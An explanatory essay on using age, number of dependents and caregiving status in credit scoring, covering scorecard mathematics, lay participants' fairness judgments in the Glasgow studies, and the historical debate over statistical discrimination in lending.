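# Age, dependents and caregiving status as inputs to automated credit scoring

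## How credit scores are built and where personal circumstances enter

Credit scoring uses statistics to rank people by how likely they are to repay a loan. A bank, a card issuer or a shop that offers instalments runs an applicant's details through a model and compares the resulting number, the credit score, with a threshold. Some scores come from specialist companies, such as FICO in the United States or SCHUFA in Germany, which work mainly from records of how people have handled earlier credit. Lenders also build their own application scores, which can use anything the applicant has written on the form.

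Personal circumstances enter a credit score mostly through the application form. The form nearly always includes age and often includes the number of dependents, meaning the children or adults whom the borrower supports financially. It seldom includes caregiving status, meaning whether the borrower looks after a child or an ill, disabled or older person, paid or unpaid. Whether a lender should use any of this information depends largely on what it uses it for.

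### From past loans to points

To build a credit score, a lender takes loans it made some years ago and labels each one as repaid or defaulted. Default means failure to repay as agreed, and lenders usually count a loan as defaulted if it becomes 90 days or more overdue within a set period. The lender then looks for facts known on the day of application that distinguished borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. For example, *Credit scoring*, by the British bank first direct, reports that people with county court judgments against them (court orders to pay a debt) have proved less likely to keep up payments.

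Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin point out in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2024) that a lender observes default only among people it lent to. If its loan officers used to turn away most single parents, its records contain few of them, and those few probably looked unusually safe.

Next the lender groups borrowers by each fact and measures how strongly each group is associated with repayment. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, an online textbook chapter, demonstrates this with 4,000 simulated loans, of which 818 default. Borrowers whose debts are below a tenth of their income make up 13.4% of the repayers and 4.3% of the defaulters. Practitioners call the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(13.4/4.3) ≈ 1.14, the group's weight of evidence. The most indebted group has a weight of −1.28. The same procedure applies to age bands, or to "no children, one child, two or more".

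A logistic regression then combines the facts. It is a formula for the odds of repayment, that is, the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting, and it is additive on the logarithmic scale:

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is the weight of evidence of the applicant's group. Fitting sets the b's to the values that make the observed repayments and defaults most probable. If age adds no information to what income and payment history supply, its b is near zero.

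A log-odds of 3.4 means little to a loan officer, so lenders rescale it:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

The lender settles the two constants by choosing how many points should correspond to a doubling of the odds, and which score should stand for some reference odds. Doubling the odds always adds ln 2, about 0.6931, to the log-odds. So factor × ln 2 has to equal the points to double the odds, and

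factor = points to double the odds / ln 2

With 20 points per doubling of the odds, the factor is 28.854. If 600 points should mean odds of 50 to 1, the offset is 600 − 28.854 × ln 50, or 487.12. On that scale, 620 means 100 to 1 and 580 means 25 to 1. Because the log-odds is a sum, the score is too, so the lender can print the whole model as a table of points per answer. Citizens Advice's *How lenders decide whether to give you credit* describes scoring to the British public as points for each fact.

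Machine-learning models can keep the same scale. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) describes converting to log-odds and then to points as one common way of presenting scores. But in a model made of many decision trees, being 24 isn't worth a fixed number of points, because its effect depends on the rest of the file.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, Ruth is 45 and has no dependents, and Dana is 24 and supports two children. They have the same income, rent, job tenure and payment record, and they apply for the same loan from a lender that uses the scale above and scores both age and dependents directly.

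| | Ruth | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Everything they have in common | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Age | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Dependents | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| ln(odds of repayment) | 3.40 | 2.45 |
| Odds of repayment | 30 to 1 | 11.6 to 1 |
| Predicted chance of default | 3.2% | 7.9% |
| Score | 585 | 558 |

The lender's cut-off is 560, which corresponds to odds of 12.5 to 1, so it accepts Ruth and refuses Dana. Age accounts for about 20 of the 27 points between them and the children for about 7. Dana would have passed without children, with a score of 565, or at 45 with two children, with 578. In the United States she might receive a letter modelled on the *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending. The letter would give the reasons for refusal and include the statement that her application "did not score a sufficient number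 of points".

Dana's predicted chance of repaying is still above 92%. Most people like her whom the lender refuses would have repaid, but the lender cannot tell which ones. A model without age and dependents would give the two women identical scores, because nothing else distinguishes them. Real 24-year-olds and 45-year-olds differ in much more than age, so leaving out the two fields would rarely make their scores identical.

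### Score, affordability test and eligibility rule

Reaching the cut-off score does not guarantee approval. Skipton, a British building society, agrees to applications that reach its pass level only "subject to affordability and full underwrite". An affordability test calculates whether the borrower's income covers living costs and the new repayments. Bank of Scotland's *What is a credit score?* also treats affordability as separate from the score.

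Suppose Ruth and Dana each take home $2,400 a month, pay $1,100 in rent and bills and need $500 to live on, and the loan would cost $350 a month. Ruth has $800 left before the repayment and can manage it. If each child costs $250, Dana has $300 left and falls $50 short. (Real lenders often take such amounts from living-cost tables.)

When a lender calculates disposable income, it deducts the cost of supporting an applicant's children, regardless of how other parents have repaid their loans. In the credit score, dependents count only because borrowers with children defaulted more or less often in the lender's past data. That association might run in either direction, and it might vanish once the model includes disposable income. A lender that scores dependents and also deducts their cost may be counting the same children against the applicant twice. Whether it is depends on whether the number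 of dependents still predicts default among people with equal money left over.

Age enters an affordability test mainly when a loan would run past retirement and the borrower's income is likely to drop before the last payment, because age itself is not an expense. But age does help predict whether someone will repay on time. Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, found that almost 10% of people who took out new non-mortgage loans in 2019 ran into payment problems within five months. Older borrowers were less likely to have these problems, as were those with high income or surplus discretionary income. The finding supports a statistical role for age in a score, though it does not explain why younger borrowers fall behind.

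Caregiving can add nursery or paid carer fees to an applicant's budget. Unpaid care more often reduces working hours, and the income figure then already reflects it. A lender that also took points off for being a carer would need another reason.

Lenders also apply eligibility rules, which exclude people whatever their score. The usual rule is a minimum age, since minors generally cannot make a binding loan contract. Santander's *Data Protection Statement* gives eligibility as an example of why the bank collects date of birth, and HRBS's *Credit Reference Agency Information Notice* (2023) says that firms may check age with credit bureaus when a product is open only to certain ages. Lenders can also set a maximum age. A lender that requires every mortgage to end by the borrower's 75th birthday will refuse a 25-year loan to a 55-year-old with a perfect credit record. Lenders need to justify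 such a rule separately, because the accuracy of the credit score has no bearing on it.

### Proxies, discrimination and accuracy

A model uses age directly when age is one of its inputs. It can also use age indirectly through a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a trait the model does not contain. For example, the age of a person's oldest credit card carries information about the person's age. According to VantageScore's *Is Age a Factor in Your Credit Score?* (2023), the company does not use a customer's age, but it does use the ages of the oldest and newest accounts and the average age of all accounts. FICO's *Age Before Beauty, Credit Worthiness Before Youth* reports that older consumers generally score higher, although age is not an input. This pattern would be expected if account history tracks age, but it would also occur if older people paid more reliably,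 so it cannot by itself show how much of the difference comes from the proxy.

Hurlin and colleagues describe a "triangulation effect", in which a flexible model combines harmless-looking variables and reveals group membership that none of them would reveal alone. For example, a recent first address, a student loan and a single new card would together narrow down most people's age quite well.

A protected characteristic is a personal trait on which the law in question forbids discrimination. Disparate treatment, which Europeans call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of such a trait. Where age is protected, taking 20 points off Dana's score for being 24 is an example, although a statute may permit it. Disparate impact, which Europeans call indirect discrimination, is harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks sufficient justification. A lender that required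 ten years of credit history would exclude nearly everyone under 28 without asking anyone's age, and it would have to show a good enough business reason for the rule. US credit rules have called this the effects test, but the CFPB's current *Rules concerning evaluation of applications* no longer recognise it.

Lenders usually justify using a variable by pointing to accuracy, most often measured by the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three repayers score 585, 570 and 550, and two defaulters score 560 and 540. The repayer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Because the AUC depends only on order, a model can rank people well and still overstate everyone's risk. A variable can also barely move the AUC while changing the decision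 for many people who, like Dana, are close to the cut-off.

Tree models often improve AUC only slightly over scorecards. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* cites 2022 work in which a carefully built scorecard came within one or two percent of the AUC of well-tuned tree models.

### What scoring companies and lenders use

According to myFICO's *What's not in my FICO® Scores*, FICO scores exclude age, sex, marital status, salary, occupation, employment history and place of residence. They also exclude child and family support obligations, even when these appear on the credit report. Because the scores use only information from the report, they cannot include a count of dependents taken from an application form. FICO says US law bars credit scoring from considering sex and marital status. It does not say the same of age, and it notes that other scores may consider age. US rules allow a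 statistically sound score to use age as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.

In Germany, SCHUFA introduced a new score with twelve criteria in 2026. The consumer finance publisher Biallo (2026) reports the company's statement that age, origin, sex and name are not among them. People still complained about age. The federation of German consumer advice centres (vzbv) collected cases from March to May 2026 for *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). One person objected that the criterion "age of the oldest credit card" discriminates against the young. A 22-year-old wrote that the score treated ordinary facts of life at his age as risk factors. The federation selected striking cases and warns that they do not show how often such cases occur. SCHUFA would presumably reply that a short credit history predicts default, and these cases cannot disprove that.

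In Sweden, the credit bureau UC lists marital status, sex and age among the contents of a credit report in its *Kreditinformation*. A lender that buys the report therefore receives these details, whether or not any score uses them.

Direct use of age is easiest to find in lenders' own application scores. Furniture Choice's *Will you credit score me and if so, what does this mean?*, written for British shoppers who want to pay in instalments, explains that applicants earn points for answers "such as age, income and occupation". Intelligent Finance's *Credit scoring* includes age in the profile that the lender may score. Santander UK's *About your application and credit scoring* (2019) lists age, occupation and income among the details behind the bank's decisions. The 2023 version omits this list, but the leaflet is also shorter, so the omission is weak evidence that the model changed.

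The evidence on dependents is older and thinner. Drawing on literature from 1992 to 2006, Chan and Seow's *Big Brother Is Scoring You* (2013) describes lenders combining age, marital status and dependents from the application form with bureau data in a scorecard. Current statements tend to treat dependents as a household cost. Halifax's *Sharing income and expenses details with us* asks customers how many people depend on them financially and how much they spend each month on education or care, alongside questions about income and rent. Halifax does not say that either answer earns or loses points.

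It is hard to establish how many lenders use these facts in scoring, partly because lenders are reluctant to publish their models. When the German data protection authority ULD (2005) sent a questionnaire on scoring to 500 banks, 29 replied. Industry surveys have since become much larger. The consultancy Forrester questioned 1,195 decision-makers in eleven countries for Experian (2025), but to compare machine learning with traditional scorecards. Lenders can use age in either, so the comparison doesn't show how many do.

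Caregiving is the hardest of the three to trace because it can affect a score even when no field records it. Bank transactions may reveal nursery fees, a carer's benefit, or a salary that halves for nine months after a birth. Resurs Bank's *Personvernerklæring*, the privacy notice of a Nordic lender, covers transaction data from customers' accounts at other banks as well as age, sex and marital status. A lender may collect such data without using it in a score, but some scores now on sale do use cash flow. Experian advertised one on its *credit scoring* page in November 2025, claiming a 40% improvement in predictive accuracy over conventional models. Such a model could lower a parent's score because her salary fell during leave, and the lender might never learn that caregiving was the cause.

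## What lay participants said about a credit-rating model: the Glasgow studies

Borrowers rarely have a say in what counts as a fair credit score. In several studies, researchers at the University of Glasgow and the Japanese technology company Fujitsu showed credit models to lay participants (people without training or professional experience in AI) and asked what would make the models fair. Many participants were worried about the use of age, and a fair number about the use of dependents, but far fewer asked lenders to stop using either.

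### The 2026 study

The most detailed of these studies is *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 30 people through social media and university channels. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher, thinking aloud while using a program the team had written.

The program displayed a logistic regression model, the same type of formula as an ordinary scorecard, that sorted applicants into "good credit" and "bad credit". It was trained on the German Credit data, a file widely used in fairness research that contains 20 facts about each of 1,000 borrowers. The model correctly classified 76% of the 200 applicants set aside for testing. This is a modest result, since 70% of the borrowers in the file are good credits and a lender that approved everyone would be right about 70% of the time.

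Participants had three tasks:

1. In about 20 minutes, they picked the features they considered crucial for judging whether the model was fair, and ranked them.
2. In about 55 minutes, they chose a fairness metric for the features they had picked, or described their own. A fairness metric is a formula that turns an idea of fair treatment into a number. They also set a threshold, the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept, on a scale from 0% to 100%.
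3. In about 10 minutes, they reconsidered their ranking.

Luo and colleagues analysed the answers of 26 of the 30. These were the features that participants chose most often:

| Feature | Chosen by (of 26) | Ranked in the top three by |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | 18 |
| Foreign worker | 21 | 11 |
| Age | 20 | 13 |
| Telephone registered | 15 | 8 |
| Dependents | 12 | 4 |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 | 8 |

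Participants chose about six features on average, and at least one person chose each feature except the amount of credit. Nearly half chose dependents, although the law does not protect that trait in the way it protects age and gender. The program may have nudged people towards age by explaining what protected features are and colouring them orange in one of its diagrams, but it did not highlight dependents in this way.

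Participants who chose a feature wanted the model's decisions checked for bias on that feature. One said his choices were things he didn't want "this AI to discriminate against". A lender could satisfy someone who chose age by keeping age in the model and showing that it hardly ever changed a decision. Removing age could still leave the model failing the check, because other variables can act as proxies for it.

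Three of the 26 participants said the model should exclude certain features entirely. They named telephone, gender, foreign worker, length of residence and other instalment plans, but not age or dependents.

### Why they objected

Sixteen participants said that at least one feature had nothing to do with repaying a loan. Luo and colleagues counted reasons across all features, so the sixteen were not all talking about age. One of them said that lenders should look at whether people can pay the loan back, not at how old they are. Another said that experienced older business people earn a lot, but so do very young internet celebrities, and concluded that nobody can judge a person's credit by age.

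The Swedish regulator's findings on payment problems cast doubt on this as a claim about averages. But the remark about internet celebrities makes a different point, that even a correct group average may be a poor guide to a particular member. Philosophers have long argued about how much this matters. Participants could look up how much weight the model gave each feature, so some who called age irrelevant may have known that the model used it.

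Twelve participants objected to judging people by inherent traits and social labels. One compared it to looking at others "through tinted glasses". This objection does not depend on how well the trait predicts default. I expect it to be stronger for age than for dependents, because people can't choose their age.

Nine participants said that some features miss the information that matters. They criticised the telephone feature most often, and one participant called it "nonsense". (US credit rules forbid scoring on telephone listings.) Six thought a stable income mattered more than features such as dependents. One of these argued that if an applicant has a job, a salary and a decent credit history, it makes no difference whether they support children or parents.

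Two participants also noticed that a lender can count the same dependents twice, in this case through savings rather than living costs. One worried that a model would rely too heavily on dependents, "because they're so connected to the other ones". The other said that someone with dependents probably has less in savings, so the two "go together".

One response to the third task illustrates how participants were thinking. A 21-year-old woman replaced credit history with age on her list because she thought age "really does not matter" to the decision, while credit history does. She wanted to guard against the model using factors she considered irrelevant.

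Four of the 30 recruits thought differently, and Luo and colleagues left them out of the analysis. They wanted the lender to consider only whether an applicant could afford to repay, using facts such as the amount of credit, existing loans and the state of the applicant's bank account. One said that a bank does not exist to act "on the basis of morality only". Two of the four added that everyone should go through the same procedure.

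Because of this exclusion, the figure of 20 out of 26 covers only people who already accepted that a model's results for different groups matter. The four deliberately ignored demographic facts such as gender and would probably have ignored age for the same reason, so they were hardly defending its use. Their principle could justify either using or ignoring dependents, since supporting children reduces what a borrower can afford.

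### Age and counterfactual fairness

For age, the most popular metric was counterfactual fairness, which five people chose. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, define it as a person receiving the same result in the actual world and in one where that person belongs to a different demographic group. The program tested this by changing each applicant's age group, leaving every other fact alone and running the model again. The measure of unfairness is then

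share changed = applicants whose result changes / all applicants

A perfectly fair model would score 0% by this definition. The five participants accepted 6% on average, equivalent to 12 of the 200 test applicants. One accepted no changes.

Dana, the 24-year-old in the invented example, would pass if the lender recorded her as 45, so she counts towards the share of decisions changed. Ruth would lose 20 points if recorded as 24, but she does not count because she would still pass, with 565 points against a cut-off of 560. A model can therefore score age directly and still do well on this metric, provided age rarely changes a decision. A lender with few applicants near its cut-off could deduct many points for youth and keep the share within 6%.

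Another gap in this test is that it detects direct use of age but misses proxies for it. If a lender removes age from its model, changing an applicant's age cannot change the result, so the lender scores a perfect 0%. The model could still use the age of the applicant's oldest credit card, which the program leaves unchanged. A more demanding test would shorten the credit history of anyone it made younger, but somebody would have to decide which facts about a person depend on age and by how much.

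Luo and colleagues also defined age narrowly. Following the usual practice with the German data, they divided applicants into those under 25 and everyone else. A model could therefore have treated 70-year-olds much worse than 40-year-olds without any of the metrics showing it. The only participant over 50 was a man of 76, and he did not put age on his list.

No participant chose demographic parity for any feature, although it is one of the metrics researchers use most. Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same proportion of each group. If applicants under 25 default more often, a lender could achieve it only by accepting riskier young applicants or refusing safer older ones. The participants mostly seem to have wanted two people who differ only in age to get the same answer. A lender can do that and still approve a smaller share of young applicants, because they tend to have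 lower incomes and shorter credit records.

### Dependents and conditional statistical parity

Opinions on dependents were more scattered. Of the ten people who settled on a metric for dependents, three chose conditional statistical parity. It compares approval rates between groups, but only among people who are alike in some respect that a lender may properly consider:

gap = P(approved | L = l, group A) − P(approved | L = l, group B)

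Here L is the legitimate feature, such as savings, and l is a particular level of it. The program offered four such features (job, savings, length of employment and credit history) and took them one at a time. Luo and colleagues illustrate the metric with gender and length of employment:

| Time in present job | Men rated good | Women rated good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 4 years | 74 of 81 (91%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 2 points |
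| 1 to 4 years | 33 of 41 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | under 1 point |
| Under 1 year or unemployed | 17 of 23 (74%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 points |

For dependents, the program would compare, for example, people with one dependent and people with two at the same level of savings. The three participants accepted an average gap of 3.5%, based on two answers of 5% and one of 0.5%.

The woman who answered 0.5% reasoned much like a lender. She said that if she owned a bank and saw an applicant with many dependents, she would want to check for something else, such as a higher salary or more savings. She thought dependents were a reason for a lender to ask whether there was enough money.

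Her reason does not fit her metric very well. If the bank requires more savings from people with more dependents, then among applicants with equal savings it will approve fewer of those with large families, and the gap will soon exceed 0.5%. She is describing something closer to an affordability test. A fairness measure for such a bank would compare applicants with the same amount left over after household costs. The program could not do this because the German file does not record income. The file's nearest substitute is the instalment as a share of disposable income, which was not among the four conditions offered.

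Other participants wanted dependents to make no difference. Two chose counterfactual fairness, and two more combined it with equal opportunity, which measures whether the model approves the same proportion of creditworthy people in each group. One of those who combined the two said the model should give a person the same prediction however many dependents they have. She and the would-be bank owner are both counted among the 12 who chose dependents, although they would give a lender opposite instructions.

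Luo and colleagues emphasise how strict the thresholds were compared with those AI developers commonly use, which allow differences of 10% or 20%. I think this comparison needs care for two reasons. First, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, the percentages measure different things under different metrics. For example, 6% of applicants getting a different decision is not the same as a 6-point gap in approval rates. Second, participants were not asked to weigh a stricter threshold against more defaults or more expensive loans.

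In a test set of 200, one applicant's result can determine whether a model meets a threshold as tight as 3.5%. The table above fails that threshold because of the gap in its last row. If the model had approved one more man in that row, the gap would have been under 2 points and the whole table would have passed.

### Participants who wrote their own rules

In a follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people what fairness meant to them before introducing the metrics. A researcher and a new program then helped each person turn their answer into a rule that a computer could check. The study used the same data and type of model as before.

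This time participants could also set rules about which features the model used. For this, the program drew on a 2018 proposal by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues to judge a procedure by the features it uses. Nine of the 18 participants wanted some features left out, and eight thought some could stay but should carry little or no weight.

One should not read this as nine votes against age. One participant's list of exclusions was gender, foreign worker and telephone, and another's was gender, telephone and purpose. Age does appear in the rule of a 19-year-old man, who wanted the model to

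- use credit history and savings,
- give gender and age a weight of exactly zero, and
- give credit history more weight than anything else.

In a logistic regression, forcing a feature's weight to zero while fitting the model has the same effect on the score as leaving the feature out. One participant asked why a lender would collect gender or foreign-worker status if it was going to exclude them, then partly answered her own question by mentioning statistical reasons. Collecting such data lets a lender check how its model treats different groups. Without its customers' ages, for example, it would have to guess whether the model treats the young worse.

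A 27-year-old man defined two protected age groups, people under 25 and people over 65, whereas the usual treatment of the German data protects only the young. His definition also rules out a simple correction, because adding points steadily with age would help one of his groups and hurt the other. Another participant thought the people who usually suffer are those aged 18 to 25, "maybe up to 30".

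A 33-year-old woman was more sympathetic to lenders. She wanted decisions to rest on savings and salary, but she accepted that some age groups "indeed have a higher risk" and could understand a bank having "a little bias" for that reason. This was the clearest statement in either study that age might both predict risk and be acceptable to use.

The participants wrote 47 rules. Fifteen simply applied an existing metric to a feature, and only one of those fifteen concerned age. Some participants treated people with more than two dependents as a group in need of protection. Participants averaged 89 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts at the end, which suggests that the rules did not result from confusion.

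### Feedback on individual loan decisions

Interviews like these reveal participants' reasons, but they take hours and reach few people. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, used a quicker method with larger groups recruited online. Participants had 20 minutes to look through loan applications, mark the model's decisions as unfair, and change how much weight the model should give each feature. The model was more complicated, built from many decision trees, and used 49 features from Home Credit, a public dataset of loan applications.

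The first study had 58 participants. Age was the feature they most often used to filter applications (26 people). Twenty-three people changed the weight on age, raising it by 63% on average. Twenty-eight changed the weight on gender and cut it by an average of 73%. Participants also wanted much more weight on income.

The average increase in the weight given to age seems to conflict with reading the Glasgow interviews as evidence that the public rejects age as an input, but it may not mean quite that. A few very large increases can drive an average percentage. A higher weight also does not show which age groups participants wanted the model to favour. Someone might have raised it because they thought the lender was being too hard on young people, or too lenient.

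In the second study, 66 other people gave feedback, and this time the program retrained the model while they worked and showed them the effect on fairness. Age was adjusted by 44 people, more than any other feature, and the average change was a cut of 1.5%. That average is close to zero, but many large increases and cuts could have cancelled out. It is hard to say why the result differed from the first study. Participants could now see the effects of their changes, and the program displayed age by default as a protected characteristic, but the people and the training data were also different.

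Taka and colleagues also retrained a single model on the combined feedback of all 66 people in the second study. Although the participants were trying to make the model fairer, the gap in approval rates between age groups widened. Before retraining, the lowest approval rate of any age group was 68% of the highest. Retraining on only the decisions that participants had marked as unfair lowered this to 63%, and adding their preferred weights lowered it to 53%.

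The participants may not have minded this. When asked beforehand what fairness in lending meant, 31 of the 66 chose the statement that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them. Another 25 said that groups protected by law should not suffer disproportionately, and nine said that similar people should get similar treatment. The most popular view is close to counterfactual fairness, and the combined feedback left the model's score for age on that measure roughly unchanged. The score was 0.85 out of 1, which roughly means that changing an applicant's age altered 15% of decisions. The five people interviewed later would have tolerated 6%.

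Dependents attracted little interest in the second study. Three people filtered applications by number of children, and no more than three added it to the fairness display, whereas nearly half of the interview participants had chosen dependents. I suspect that much of the difference comes from the format. The interviews covered 20 features with a patient researcher, which gave people time to think about children. Participants in the second study had 49 features and 20 minutes, so they probably focused on what was on the screen, and 17 of them complained of too much information or too little time.

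The group also held workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists at a bank in Italy to find out what each profession needed to investigate a model's fairness (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Responsible AI*). Luo and colleagues report in *EARN Fairness* that work on lending has found that data scientists prefer to compare groups, while lending experts look mainly at individual fairness. If that is right, loan officers, like the lay participants, tend to start from the individual case.

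### Caregiving came up only in passing

None of these studies asked about caregiving directly. The German file records how many people the borrower is liable to maintain, but not whether the borrower looks after anyone. A woman who spends her evenings caring for her father, who has his own pension, would be recorded as having no dependents, while a divorced man who pays maintenance for children he never sees would be recorded as having some.

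Two participants interviewed by Luo and colleagues brought up caregiving while discussing dependents. One mentioned borrowers who look after children, parents or elderly people, and said that refusing loans to caregivers would be "a bit discriminatory". The other said that caring for one or two people is part of daily life and that, since everyone has a family, a lender should not treat caregiving as a reason to refuse a loan.

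Two participants volunteered this view, which shows that the objection occurs to people but not much else. It is also unclear how the other participants' principles would apply. Those who said that a stable income is what matters would presumably approve a carer with a steady salary. In a case nobody put to them, the same principle could count against a mother whose pay has halved during parental leave, even if she will be back at work in six months.

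### Young participants and a faulty file

Luo and colleagues describe their study as qualitative, and its counts should not be generalised to the public. Eighteen of the 26 participants were in their twenties, and 15 had never applied for a loan. All attended in person, and most had at least a bachelor's degree, though they came from a range of professions and countries. The published details do not include whether anyone had children or cared for a relative, so it is unclear whether the 12 who chose dependents were speaking from experience. The follow-up was similar, with participants aged 19 to 46.

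A young sample could skew the results on age in either direction. People who were recently under 25 might resent a model that penalises under-25s, but they might also give little thought to what happens to borrowers of 70. In the first online study, Taka and colleagues found no effect of participants' own age, gender or ethnicity on how their feedback changed the model's fairness, though with 58 people they could have detected only a fairly large effect.

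The loans in the German data date from 1973 to 1975, and whoever assembled the file included far more bad credits than a bank would normally have. More seriously, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) warns that the widely used version "suffers from severe errors in the coding information", meaning that some labels give the wrong meaning for the numbers in the file. Ulrike Grömping set out the corrections in a 2019 report, *South German Credit Data*.

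The dependents field looks suspect even without the corrections. The participant who remarked that everyone has a family was looking at a chart of the data and had noticed that most applicants had one dependent and a few had two, "so, that means all of the applicants have dependents". It is very hard to believe that a bank lent to 1,000 people and every one of them had exactly one or two dependents. More likely, 1 and 2 are codes for bands, such as "up to two" and "three or more", and somebody later mistook them for a count.

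If so, the coding error affects some findings more than others. Participants picked dependents from a list based on the word and its description, so the error does not affect those choices or the general reasons they gave. But any result the program calculated for dependents would have compared small families with large ones while being labelled as a comparison of one dependent with two. Anyone who looked at that result before choosing a metric or a threshold was misinformed, so the 3.5% is weaker evidence than the 12 choices. The remark that everyone has dependents, one of only two on caregiving, also rested partly on the error.

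The error could matter more in the follow-up, which used the same file. A rule protecting people with more than two dependents would not cover any applicant whose recorded number is 1 or 2. When a group was missing from the data, the program generated artificial applicants resembling the real ones. So a participant might have watched the program test the treatment of large families on artificial applicants, even though the file contained real large families labelled "2".

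The gender data may also be unreliable, because the researchers had to extract it from a field that combines sex with marital status. If any code in that field covers both men and women, nobody can tell which of those applicants were men and which were women. Age is more reliable because the file gives it in years, but young applicants' circumstances have changed. A 24-year-old applicant in 1974 may well have been working for eight years, and would have had no student loan or credit card for a model to use.

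## The argument over judging borrowers by group statistics

In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978), Noel Capon complained that a points system can be objective and still let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. In *Credit Scoring Systems* (1982), in the *Journal of Marketing*, he objected that lenders scored any trait that correlated with default without explaining why it should matter. The law professor Jeff Sovern recalls a 1982 article about a scoring system that counted the first letter of the applicant's last name.

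Developers chose variables largely by trial. American Banker's *Managing Credit Risk Means Getting the Right Mix*, a defence of scoring, describes a typical project as finding 50 or 60 facts with some predictive value and keeping 10 or 12. If a developer tested 60 useless facts at the customary 5% significance level, about three would look useful by luck. Testing the score on loans not used to build it would expose most of these, probably including the initial letter.

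Age would often pass that check, so requiring lenders to explain why it predicts default needs a justification other than bad statistics. One practical justification is that a lender that knows why young borrowers default can often measure the cause directly, such as low savings or a job that began last month, and leave age out. Another is that a lender with no prior theory can find an explanation for any result afterwards. For example, it could attribute a higher default rate among borrowers with children to the expense of raising them, or a lower rate to parents being more settled.

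The scoring industry answered that scores are meant to predict repayment, and that anyone with the loan records can check whether they do. The retailer Montgomery Ward told Congress that each characteristic "earns" its weight by separating good accounts from bad ones.

Its other answer was that human judgment was worse. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of Fair Isaac (now FICO), recounts a 1970 project for the lender Household Finance. An executive there believed that a black customer would not pay as well as a white one, other things being equal. Fair Isaac co-founder Earl Isaac had his team build scorecards with and without race, and the results were identical. As Poon points out, the test covered only people Household had already accepted, so its black customers may have been unusually likely to repay.

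American Banker's article claims that switching from loan officers' judgment to scoring typically cuts delinquencies by 20% to 30% at the same acceptance rate. That figure compares whole scorecards with loan officers, so even if it is right, a scorecard without age might do nearly as well.

### What Congress heard

Congress had heard both sides before Capon wrote. In 1974 it barred lenders from considering sex or marital status. The House Banking Committee held hearings in April 1975 on extending the ban to age, race and other traits, and the Senate held its own in July.

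Much of the evidence on age came from John Martin, who spoke for two associations of retired people. He brought letters from members whom lenders had refused. A Mr Brown of New Jersey was invited to apply for a MasterCharge card and then rejected, although he and his wife had a retirement income of over $14,000, $50,000 in securities, an apartment they owned outright and no debts beyond $50 at Texaco. A Chicago bank withdrew one of its credit accounts from customers when they reached 63. Arthur Flemming, chairman of the US Commission on Civil Rights, wanted lenders to treat older people as individuals even where a study showed their risk to be "a little bit greater". His commission went further and recommended that lenders use no actuarial or statistical findings when judging an applicant.

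Richard Cremer of Montgomery Ward replied that people like the Browns were victims of the old method, in which a lender picked a suspect group and refused everyone in it. He called this blackballing. Montgomery Ward scored about 12 facts together, and no single fact was enough to refuse an applicant. Its 26 scorecards allowed roughly half a trillion combinations of answers. Other industry witnesses asked Congress to forbid only decisions based "solely" on a trait, which would have left scoring largely untouched. John Dillon of National BankAmericard, a credit card company, supported a ban on using race, religion or national origin but asked Congress to treat age differently, because he considered it a significant factor in creditworthiness.

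Cremer's answer succeeds as an argument against blanket rules, because a scorecard would at least have given the Browns credit for what they owned. But a trait can still decide the outcome when it is only one of twelve, as age did for Ruth and Dana. Sheldon Feldman of the Federal Trade Commission gave the committees a worse case. One of Household's scoring guides could award seven points to a white applicant, four to an applicant of Spanish origin and none to a black applicant. Two people alike in every other respect could get different decisions because of race. Household said the guide was a trial that it had dropped voluntarily in 1970.

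Bill Fair, a co-founder of Fair Isaac, testified at the Senate Banking Committee's *Credit card redlining* hearings (1979). Senator Levin asked whether the law should let him use race if it helped to predict repayment. Fair said yes, and gave the same answer for religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin. He thought removing information from a scorecard would produce more bad loans and more unfair refusals. If Congress wanted to favour black applicants, women or the old, it should, in his view, name the group and tell lenders how much to raise that group's acceptance rate, so that everyone could see and measure the favour.

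Fair's position is consistent, but it would let lenders use any trait that predicts repayment. Gosseries (2014), in *What Makes Age Discrimination Special?*, explains why a reliable predictor may still be unacceptable. If a society keeps an ethnic group out of good schools and jobs, membership of that group will reliably predict lower skills because of that exclusion. A lender therefore needs an argument beyond prediction for using a trait, and such an argument might succeed for age but fail for race.

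Congress added age and race to the law in 1976 and gave scoring no general exemption. Poon argues that Fair Isaac gained anyway, because a scorecard let a lender show that it had treated applicants consistently.

### Judged by what other people did

Flemming complained that a lender refuses one person because of how others behaved. Economists call this statistical discrimination. A lender that cannot observe how reliable a person is judges them partly by the average for their group. This differs from the discrimination that Gary Becker described in 1957, in which people give up income to avoid dealing with a group they dislike. Lenders that discriminate in Becker's sense should lose profits to competitors, a point the staff of a national commission on consumer finance emphasized in 1972. But statistical discrimination is profitable when the averages are right, so competition would encourage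 it.

Edmund Phelps published the classic model in 1972. In simplified form, the lender's estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = k × own record + (1 − k) × group average

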